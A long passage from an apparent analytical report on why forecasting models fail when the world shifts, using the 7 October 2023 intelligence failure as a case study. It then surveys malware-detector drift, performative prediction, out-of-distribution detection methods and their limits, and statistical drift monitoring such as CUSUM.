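On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel along the length of the border. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. The Israeli army found that some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The most extreme scenario that the army's Southern Command had prepared involved several dozen attackers at six to eight points, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*.

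Israel had collected much evidence beforehand. In 2018, its intelligence services uncovered an early version of the invasion plan, which they called "Jericho Wall", and in May 2022 military intelligence obtained a more detailed one. In the summer of 2023, conscripts who watched Gaza through surveillance cameras reported that Hamas fighters were practising the destruction of border posts and attacking mock-ups of Israeli tanks. A non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit 8200, known publicly as V., connected the training with the plan. In an email quoted by the IDA, an American research institute, V. warned that Hamas forces had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

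The conscripts were supposed to notice departures from the daily pattern of life in Gaza, much as a novelty detector would, and they did. The failure was in how officers interpreted what they saw. Jones and Pinfold write that career officers viewed the training as a way to maintain the fighters' skills and morale, and that Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed the conscripts' reports as alarmist. According to Ynetnews, most senior officers who discussed the plan regarded it as a framework for building up forces rather than something Hamas was about to carry out.

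Their reading of the training had some basis. A group that trains all the time runs the same drills whether or not it is about to attack, so an analyst can learn very little from one more drill. V.'s argument was stronger because the drills matched a written plan. Hamas's restraint was similarly ambiguous. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a former lieutenant colonel in military intelligence says that analysts saw Hamas stay out of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a rival armed group, and took this as evidence that Israel had deterred Hamas. But a group saving its strength for a surprise attack would also have stayed out.

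Hamas used at least two of the tactics described above. Mass protests along the fence, a familiar event, gave cover for placing explosives there. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that the army's investigation also found that Hamas had publicly sought a ceasefire while preparing the attack. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas members, who knew that Unit 8200 was listening, probably also said what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. The months of open training may have made such activity seem normal, though it is unclear whether Hamas intended this. The attack itself was openly new, and Hamas hit the sensors as it began. An army inquiry into the fall of one outpost, described in Ynetnews' *IDF probe*, found that the attackers struck intelligence-gathering systems in the area at the start.

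### Was technology, doctrine or leadership to blame?

The best-documented cause is the army's doctrine that Hamas was deterred. According to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*, a committee of experts appointed by the chief of staff found that army units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence". Another review, led by the retired general Roni Numa, examined how the army had handled Jericho Wall. A July 2026 report in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed gave the review's preliminary view that the belief in deterrence had lasted through three chiefs of staff, and that the army had misinterpreted information rather than lacked it.

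In the weeks before Hamas's 2023 attack, the Israeli army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but Ynetnews reports that their conclusions largely agreed with those assumptions. In Ynetnews' *50 years and one day*, the historian Uri Bar-Joseph says that most of the military intelligence directorate was wrong in 2023, whereas in 1973 many people inside it warned of war and its head ignored them.

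Interpretation was probably only part of the problem. Hamas came close to launching the attack at least twice in the previous two years, and neither military intelligence nor the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, noticed at the time. The army also found that military intelligence collected information in Gaza too narrowly to give effective alerts, according to Ynetnews.

Technology may have contributed to that narrowness. Jones and Pinfold argue that Israel relied too heavily on intercepted communications and other technical sources when it had too few human ones. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the army's findings. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* reports that Numa said he was shocked that serious people had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners who understood the culture.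 These criticisms concern how Israel gathered and processed information, not a statistical model that put the chance of an attack too low, so the case is weak evidence about forecasting software. It does show people making a similar mistake by treating an opponent's past restraint as permanent.

Political leaders' responsibility is harder to establish. Jones and Pinfold argue that intelligence agencies deferred to assumptions set by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office, whose policy was to contain Hamas and let it keep governing Gaza. Netanyahu denies that this was his policy. The heads of the Shin Bet and of military intelligence's research division warned him in 2023 that war was becoming more likely, but his defenders say the Shin Bet chief did not mention a specific threat from Gaza. Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that political leaders knew of Jericho Wall, but Ynetnews reports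 that information about it reached Netanyahu in 2018.

The army's inquiries cannot settle this, because they cover only the army. It declared them finished on 4 October 2026, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). The country still has no independent account of the failures, as The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7, conspiracy theories* points out. Doctrine may look like the main cause partly because the army has investigated itself and nobody has investigated the government in the same way.

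### Measured drift in cybersecurity

One attack cannot show how quickly adversaries make a model obsolete. Cybersecurity provides better data because defenders see new malware every day and can test old detectors on it.

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two common tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware, and found distribution shift in the data for both. They recommend dividing a dataset into segments and testing how performance changes between them, to estimate how fast the data lose their value and how long a system will last before it needs complete retraining. For example, a detector that catches 98% of malware at first, loses two percentage points a month and has to catch at least 90% has a shelf life of four months.

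That calculation assumes that attackers will keep changing at the same pace. The detector may not last the estimated four months if one of them finds a way around it tomorrow.

Steier and colleagues also found that recent data can be valuable for their recency as well as their quality. When only recent data are useful, a modeller has less to train on, which limits how good the model can become. The limit would be much tighter for conflict forecasts. With 200 countries and a 0.5% monthly chance of an onset in each, the last six months of data would contain about six onsets.

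Early studies of Android malware reported near-perfect scores, partly because they let detectors train on apps newer than the ones they were tested on. Newer benchmarks separate training and test data by date. *LAMDA* (2025) collects more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and groups the malicious ones into 1,380 families. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors across growing gaps between training and test dates, and found that different kinds of data about the same app agreed less over time. A defender who uses one kind of data to check another would therefore see more conflicts as the system ages.

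Attackers cause only some of this drift. *LAMDA* also mentions changes in Android and in how developers work but, citing earlier research, calls malware authors' adaptive strategies the most significant cause. *DRMD* (2025) describes harmless apps changing as developers add features, and malware changing to look more like harmless apps. A fall in a detector's performance reflects both kinds of change, so it does not measure how well attackers have adapted. New cases are also hard to label quickly enough. *DRMD* cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store, while an average company can manually review 80 samples a day.

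Windows malware detectors have a similar problem. A study from the Polytechnic of Porto, described in Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026), tested detectors on data from sources other than their training data, where attackers have often disguised the malware.

Detectors can also be confidently wrong about new attacks. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's stated confidence and its accuracy, on two collections of network traffic. In one, the test data included types of attack that were absent from training, and the error rose from at most 0.007 to between 0.170 and 0.209 because the detectors labelled unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic with high confidence. In the other, the inputs had also clearly shifted but the categories of attack stayed the same, and the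 error was only between 0.025 and 0.068. Both collections are fixed, so nobody designed the attacks to fool these particular detectors. An opponent who designed attacks to fool them could probably cause larger errors.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A model can also change the data even when no one tries to deceive it, because people act on its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. It also suggests that attacks on classifiers can be treated as another case of the same problem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes self-negating predictions, like the one about the route, from self-fulfilling ones.

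In ordinary training, a modeller looks for the model θ with the smallest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so call it D(θ). The average loss becomes

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is a case and ℓ is the loss on it. Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the world in which they are tested.

Strategic warnings are meant to prevent the events they predict. In the border record from the first section, an attack followed 80 of 575 massings, or 14%. Suppose the government now reinforces the border whenever the forecast is above 10%, and this prevents three quarters of the attacks. The next record then contains the same number of massings but only 20 attacks, so the original forecast looks far too high, even though the reinforcements it prompted are the reason for the drop. A model retrained on the new record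 gives a 3.5% chance of attack, so the government stops sending reinforcements and the rate returns to 14%. No single forecast can be right under this policy, because the risk is 3.5% when the forecast is above 10% and 14% when it is below.

If the government responded more gradually, retraining might settle. Suppose it reinforces enough to lower the actual risk by half a point for each percentage point of forecast risk. Starting from 14%, successive retrainings give 7%, 10.5% and 8.75%, and eventually about 9.3%, where the forecast matches the outcome it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and worked out general conditions under which retraining reaches one. If each point of forecast risk lowered the actual risk by more than one point, the swings would grow instead.

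*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can perform very badly compared with other models the forecaster could have used, and concludes that repeated retraining is an inadequate remedy. Suppose that forecasts of war are self-fulfilling. A forecast of a 50% chance of war makes both sides mobilise, and half of such crises then end in war, while a forecast of 5% keeps both sides calm, and 5% end in war. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first leads to ten times as many wars and has a worse expected Brier score (0.25, compared with about 0.05). A modeller who started with the first forecast and kept retraining would never discover the second.

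Recording what the government did after each warning would help, because the modeller could then compare massings that prompted reinforcements with those that did not. But if reinforcements follow every warning, there is nothing to compare, as with the bread subsidy that never varied. Postponed attacks cause a similar problem. Ynetnews reports that Hamas put off its invasion at least once to improve the readiness of its elite forces. If an analyst had warned of the earlier date, the warning would probably have been recorded as a false alarm, although the plan was real.

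## Can a model detect that an input is unlike its training data?

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program that recognises targets in images. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time on the new data, but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

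These two figures come from one official's summary, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. Anyone who saw only the 90% figure would have had no reason to doubt it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is supposed to provide a reason by scoring how unlike the training data each input is and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A simpler check might have worked here. If the system recorded each sensor's angle, a rule could have compared it with the angles in the training data. Statistical detectors are more useful for differences that nobody thought to record.

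### Five ways to score an input

Most detectors work with an already trained classifier. A neural network classifier turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called features, then combines them into a raw score for each class. Below, z is the list of features for an input x, and f_c is the raw score for class c.

The simplest common detector uses the **maximum softmax probability**. The softmax function converts raw scores into probabilities:

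p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_j)

with the sum running over all classes. The detector flags an input if the largest probability is low. Suppose a classifier knows three classes: launchers, trucks and tanks. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give "launcher" a probability of 99%, and the input passes. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give it 51%, and the detector might flag the input.

This measures how hard it is to choose among the known classes. An ordinary photograph that shows both a truck and a tank can therefore be flagged, while a new kind of vehicle with a long tube on its roof may be classified as a launcher without being flagged. The Air Force program stated a confidence of 90%, so most of its errors would probably not have been flagged either.

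The **energy score** uses the same raw scores differently:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c)

A higher energy suggests that an input is less familiar. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, but the energy also depends on their size. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 and scores of 2, 1 and −8 both give a maximum probability of 73%, but the energies are −10.3 and −2.3. The detector can therefore pass the first input, which has strong evidence for two known classes, and flag the second, which has little evidence for any. However, ordinary training only teaches a classifier to get the differences right, so nothing forces the raw scores to be small for unfamiliar inputs. Far from the training data, they can become very large, which makes an unfamiliar input look familiar.

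The **Mahalanobis distance** uses the features instead of the raw scores:

D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

μ_c is the average of each feature over the training examples in class c. Σ is now a matrix that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With a single feature, D² is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average, so an input three standard deviations away scores 9. The method works best if each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. It also counts differences in every feature, including those unrelated to whether an input is new.

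The **nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from z to the features of, for example, the 50th closest training example. Using it requires no assumption about the shape of the data, but the computer has to store the training features and search through them. It also tends to flag rare but ordinary inputs, such as a state's largest routine exercise in twenty years, because they have few close neighbours.

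**Ensemble disagreement** requires several models, usually trained from different random starting points. If H(p) = −Σ p log p measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, the disagreement is

H(average of the forecasts) − average of H(each forecast)

If two models both give a 50% chance of attack, their disagreement is zero, even though the outcome is uncertain. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.37. The method fails when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data. Li and colleagues also point out that the models converge as the training data grow, so their disagreement shrinks even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this kind of detection worse.

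### How well the detectors work

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks OOD inputs above ordinary ones. This is the same metric as the AUC in the first section.

Another measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then measures the share of ordinary inputs that it also flags. Many papers use the name "FPR@95" for a different measure, the miss rate when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then measure the share of OOD inputs that also pass.

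*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on four standard image benchmarks. The average AUROC was 0.84 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.85 for the energy score, 0.86 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.73 for the Mahalanobis distance. The best version of the paper's own method reached 0.88, a modest gain over the simplest detector.

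These averages combine far OOD inputs, which differ from the training data in both subject and appearance, with near ones, which resemble it. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, pictures of digits are far and pictures of other animals are near. The difference matters a great deal in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on a strong classifier trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The table gives the best result from any detector on each set of images.

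| OOD images | OOD images missed, with 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, objects from other classes | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last set contains 655 images that were mislabelled in ImageNet, the standard image collection. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images are an unusually hard test because they had already fooled people. But they are probably closer to what worries an analyst than pictures of plants are, since a new weapon may well look like an old one.

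An input that is near for one model can be fairly far for another. The AUROC on NINCO is 0.967 in the table, but only 0.84 for a detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which used a model trained on both images and text. Park and colleagues also note that researchers decided which sets in the ImageNet benchmarks were near partly by how hard they were to detect. Some of the gap between near and far results therefore comes from how the sets were classified.

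Published results can also be too optimistic for practical use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers and found that many did worse when the classifier was not trained in the standard way. In a crisis, analysts have to choose a detector before they know which one works best.

Tuning a detector on known OOD examples can also make it worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on one collection of OOD images and tested them on other images from the same collection, which is the usual procedure. They repeated the test on a collection the detectors had not seen. For a linear rule fitted to the features of classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A detector that used no OOD examples scored 0.808. The fitted rule had mostly learned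 to recognise a particular collection. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem, but more flexible fits did. An intelligence service that tuned a detector on the last few crises might likewise get one that recognises only those crises.

### Five hundred alarms a day

Suppose an intelligence service receives 10,000 reports a day, and two of them concern something new. Its detector catches 95% of new reports and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. On an average day it raises 1.9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only 0.4% of its alarms are correct. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes analysts about 42 hours a day. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary report in 5,300.

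This detector is also better than most real ones. If the scores of new and ordinary reports follow bell curves with the same spread, its AUROC is 0.99. The next table shows results for weaker detectors and a stricter threshold under the same assumption.

| AUROC | New reports caught, with 500 false alarms a day | New reports caught, with 20 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 29% |
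| 0.85 | 43% | 8% |

With the best detector, the service could cut its false alarms from 500 to 20 and still catch two thirds of new reports, which may be worth a few hours' work. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85, about the best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k, would catch roughly one new report every six days at the same threshold. The AUROC does not show this directly because it averages over every threshold, including many that would produce thousands of alarms a day.

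The example also treats each report separately. A new event may produce dozens of reports, and testing them together can detect changes too faint to see in any one of them.

### Is detection possible in principle?

A detector learns only from ordinary data, but has to recognise inputs from processes it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets closer to the best available detector as its ordinary training data grow, whichever new process in a stated family produces the unfamiliar inputs. They prove that out-of-distribution detection cannot have this kind of guarantee without assumptions about the data distribution, although ordinary classification can.

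An example with overlapping inputs shows why. Suppose ordinary build-ups range from 10,000 to 30,000 troops. In one world, all out-of-distribution build-ups exceed 100,000, so the best detector flags only those. In another, they all involve about 20,000 troops and far outnumber ordinary ones, so the best detector flags everything near 20,000. Because the training data are identical in both worlds, an algorithm has to produce the same detector in both, and that detector must do badly in at least one.

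Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap and the algorithm can use as much training data as it needs. For example, however many ordinary build-ups are on record, one whose size falls between two recorded sizes could come from a new process.

Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results are more useful in practice. Suppose we know that every OOD build-up differs by more than 10,000 troops from every possible ordinary one. A detector can then pass anything within 10,000 of a recorded ordinary build-up and flag everything else. It never misses an OOD build-up, and its false alarms become rarer as the record grows. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold set by outside knowledge. They also prove that detection is possible if the two kinds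 of input do not overlap and one of the distributions is smooth enough. They suggest that detectors do well on many benchmarks because real data have properties like these. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work for images with clearly different subjects and styles, but that we should not expect a single method to work everywhere.

An analyst might justify assuming a gap for a new type of sensor, but that assumption is much harder to justify for an opponent who deliberately keeps his preparations within the normal range.

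### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues raise the separate objection that the detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different process. Softmax and energy scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which known class to choose, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure whether an input has unusual features.

Their clearest experiment used a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but using the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs gave an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so dogs and cats had almost the same features.

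The researchers also measured how much of the error any detector could avoid. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from both ordinary and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. Even this classifier made errors on hard sets, which suggests that the features lacked some of the information needed. In other cases the information was hidden among irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features useful for one OOD set were often the wrong ones for another.

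Giving a model an extra class for "anything else" helps only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later meets. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier recognised bottles and cans as out-of-distribution, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. Training a model to be unsure about known outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

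Defenders of detection can reply that the best methods catch nearly all far OOD images, whatever question they answer. Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its OOD examples. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper presents this as a separate problem and broadly agrees with Li and colleagues about the gap between existing detectors and what would be possible with OOD examples.

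Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that compare an image with written labels. They added labels for things outside the known classes, and flagged images that matched these better than the labels for known classes. When the added labels were about 19,600 names that a language model had supplied for things resembling the known classes, the models missed 58.6% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images on average. The average fell to 13.8% when the researchers supplied the true names of the objects. Most of the information was therefore present, and the main difficulty was knowing which alternatives to consider.

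This makes detection look more feasible for events that somebody can imagine. A system could compare incoming reports with a list of possible surprises, such as a naval quarantine or a staged border incident. The list would not help with a surprise that nobody had put on it, which is also where Li and colleagues' objection is strongest.

### Telling one kind of shift from another

Even when an alarm is correct, an analyst still needs to know what caused it before deciding what to do. A damaged sensor needs repair, a new camera may require retraining, and a new kind of weapon calls for a warning. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that several common detectors separated out-of-distribution (OOD) images from ordinary ones well, but gave similar scores to very different kinds of OOD image.

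They also proved that any single score has this limitation unless it gives every input a different value. For example, a detector might score build-ups by their distance from an average of 20,000 troops. A fall to 10,000 and a rise to 30,000 would get the same score, so the score cannot distinguish a withdrawal from a reinforcement.

The DISC method produces many scores per input using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from ordinary data. DISC adds noise to an input, uses the model to reconstruct it, and compares the reconstruction with the original at several levels of noise. For images, one comparison measures whether the structure has changed, and another whether the result would look different to a person. An upside-down photograph and a photograph of an unfamiliar object can therefore produce different patterns of scores. On images and tabular data, DISC matched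 or beat leading detectors and could also identify the type of out-of-distribution input.

The types in these experiments were particular datasets and ways of altering an image, so the results are weaker evidence that DISC could identify a type nobody had catalogued. Jaziri and colleagues also leave out label shift. In the border example, a richer description of troop counts would not show whether wars or bluffing had become more common.

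### From images to intelligence reports

Good results on images may not transfer to other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no OOD examples to learn from had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Conflict data differ from materials data, so this result doesn't prove that detectors would fail on conflict data, but it is a good reason to test detectors there before relying on them.

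Text is closer to what an intelligence service works with. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. When they gave it sentence pairs from two other collections, detectors based on its uncertainty missed more than 95% of the pairs from one and more than 92% from the other, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some of these misses could be harmless, because a model may still judge sentences from a new source correctly. Conversely, if a service changes its translation software, the wording of every report may look new although the events are routine.

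A crisis may also consist of familiar inputs in a new combination. Suppose troop numbers and military rail traffic normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. This month troop numbers are one standard deviation above average and rail traffic is one below. A detector that checks each input separately would flag neither. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 20, compared with about 1 if both had been one standard deviation above. With bell-shaped data, only about one ordinary month in 22,000 would score above 20.

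This advantage fades when the detector has many inputs. If we add 198 independent inputs that all behave normally, an ordinary month scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The strange month would score about 218 on average, less than one standard deviation higher. An analyst could test troops and trains alone, but would first have to suspect that the two were related.

An unusual combination is even harder to detect when it is spread across separate reports. One report might describe a shipment of blood supplies to a border region, and another the recall of an ambassador. Each is ordinary, and only the two together suggest an attack. With 10,000 reports a day, there are about 50 million pairs, so a detector that wrongly flagged one pair in 100,000 would raise about 500 false alarms a day.

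## How can analysts tell that a model no longer fits the world?

Monitoring pools many inputs or forecasts and tests whether the group still resembles the data the model was trained on. It can reveal shifts too small to detect from single inputs, but analysts have to wait for enough data to arrive.

### What can analysts watch?

Analysts can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs or its errors. Inputs are available immediately, but a model may have hundreds of them, and many changes in them make no difference to its forecasts. Outputs are available just as quickly, and there are far fewer of them to monitor. If the border model starts to flag 12% of border-months instead of 6%, something has changed.

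A model's errors are the most direct evidence that it no longer fits the world, but analysts can calculate them only once they know what happened. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that this information is often absent or delayed. The delay depends on the task. An analyst can check most of a model's labels for satellite images in minutes by looking at the pictures, but nobody can confirm a forecast of a year of peace until the year is over.

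Outcomes in intelligence work can also stay disputed or unknown. Governments disagree about who fired first or whether an explosion was sabotage, and researchers may revise a death toll for years. A service that forecasts a rival's secret decisions may never learn what the rival decided. When a warning leads a government to prevent an attack, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

### Comparing old data with new

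A two-sample test compares a reference sample, such as last year's reports, with a recent one, such as this week's. It calculates the probability that two samples from the same process would differ by at least this much, and raises an alarm if that probability is below a chosen level, often 5%.

For a single input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the past and recent cumulative distributions. Suppose 60% of last year's build-ups had fewer than 15,000 troops, compared with 35% of recent ones, and the gap is no larger at any other troop count. With 100 build-ups in each sample, the test flags this gap of 0.25, because chance produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time. With 30 in each, the threshold is about 0.35, so the test does not flag the same gap.

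With many inputs, an analyst can test each one separately at a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 inputs each test uses a threshold of 0.1%. The analyst can also test all the inputs together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by measuring the similarity between pairs of cases and checking whether pairs that mix old and new cases are less alike than pairs from the same sample.

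An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. She trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should do no better than chance. If it correctly labels 120 of 200 held-out reports, half of them old, she has good evidence of a shift, since guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time. The same success rate on 20 reports would be weak evidence, because guessing would get at least 12 right about 25% of the time. She can also read the reports that the classifier most confidently labels as new to get an idea of what has changed.

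In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created shifts by adding noise to the images, rotating them, or removing some images from one class. The best method overall ran KS tests on the output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier rather than on the images themselves. The table gives the share of shifts it detected.

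| New images available | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Removing images from one class, a form of label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The method detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. With 100 images, a classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% of all shifts, compared with 47% for the best method.

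A satellite may produce ten thousand images in a day, while a model that makes monthly conflict forecasts for 200 countries would need more than four years to reach that many.

### Windows and single images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on aerial photographs from the RESISC45 collection, then tested them on two other collections, AID and UCMerced, using only the scene types that the collections shared. The shifts reduced accuracy from about 98% to between 88% and 93% on AID, and to between 84% and 91% on UCMerced.

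The researchers tried three free software tools. Alibi-Detect and NannyML run statistical tests on windows of images, which the researchers set to 16, 32 or 64 images. PyTorch-OOD scores each image separately, using methods like those in the previous section. The window tests generally detected the shifts better, especially with larger windows, but took longer to compute. One test in Alibi-Detect did well even with 16 images, while one in NannyML needed many more. On the shift to UCMerced, the single-image detectors had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 with the smallest classifier, though most took less than a millisecond per image.

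The real difference in speed is larger, because these timings exclude the time it takes to fill a window. If a drone takes one usable picture every ten seconds, filling a 64-picture window takes almost 11 minutes. The detection scores are not directly comparable. Almansour and Tonguz scored the window tests by the share of shifted windows they flagged, so a test that flagged every window would score 100%, whereas a detector cannot raise its AUROC by flagging everything.

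### Adding up evidence every day

A window has to be long enough to reveal a small shift, but a long window delays the alarm for a large one. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids choosing a length. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t is today's observation, p₀ is its probability density if nothing has changed, and p₁ is its density after the change that the analyst wants to detect. The alarm sounds when the total S reaches a threshold h. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period cannot lower the total so far that it hides a later change.

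Suppose an analyst counts military flights each day and calculates x, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its normal average. If the counts follow a bell curve and she wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation, the formula adds x − 0.5 to a running total each day. An average day lowers the total by 0.5, unless the total is already near zero, and a day one standard deviation above average raises it by 0.5. Starting from zero, twelve of these higher days in a row bring the total to 6.

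The threshold determines how often the test raises a false alarm. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a simple guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h observations. To allow no more than one a year on daily data, the analyst can set h to ln(365), or 5.9. After a real change, the total grows by an average of D a day, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. This gives an approximate delay:

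delay ≈ ln(365)/D

For a bell curve whose average moves by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. Analysts can check the approximation against the average delays calculated in *XCHART Statement* (SAS Institute, 1999) for a test that is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation and gives a false alarm about every 335 observations.

| Shift | D | Delay from the formula | Delay calculated by SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
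| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 47 days | 27 days |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 12 days | 8 days |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 3 days | 3 days |

This formula gives the minimum delay for any detector only in the limit, as false alarms become extremely rare, although *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes it as a floor that no detector can beat. With one false alarm a year, the formula overstates the delay for small shifts, because a threshold of 5.9 is stricter than that rate requires. The SAS figures above use a threshold of 4. Raising it to 6 cuts false alarms almost eightfold, to one every seven years, and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only four more days.

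*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) reports that the CUSUM test is exactly optimal under a criterion that the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. Among tests with the same average time between false alarms, it favors the one with the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change and that the observations are independent. In a crisis, she does not know the new distribution in advance, and busy days tend to follow one another, which makes false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts.

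The analyst will probably also watch more than one series. If she monitors 100, each with one false alarm a year, she will get about two false alarms a week. To hold the total to one a year, she has to raise the threshold for each series to ln(36,500), which lengthens the formula's delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 12 days to 21.

Analysts take much longer to detect a change from a model's errors. Suppose the risk of a new war doubles from 0.5% to 1% a month in each of 200 countries, so that the world has two onsets a month instead of one. D is then only about 0.39 for each month of outcomes. If analysts allow one false alarm every ten years, the formula gives a delay of about a year. The true delay is probably somewhat shorter, but the calculation assumes that everyone learns of each onset at once and agrees that it happened.

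Analysts can also apply running tests to a model's outputs. *Detecting shifts in your data*, by Mejia and Gornet, describes a small example from IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies. The program counts how often a classifier predicts each class and computes a score that rises as the counts depart from what the training data would suggest. Mejia and Gornet tested it on handwritten digits after removing some of the zeros, and measured how often it detected the change within 1,000 images. A lower threshold caught more shifts but raised more false alarms. They call the method "far from the state of the art", and handwritten digits are much easier to work with than intelligence reports.

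### The sepsis alerts of April 2020

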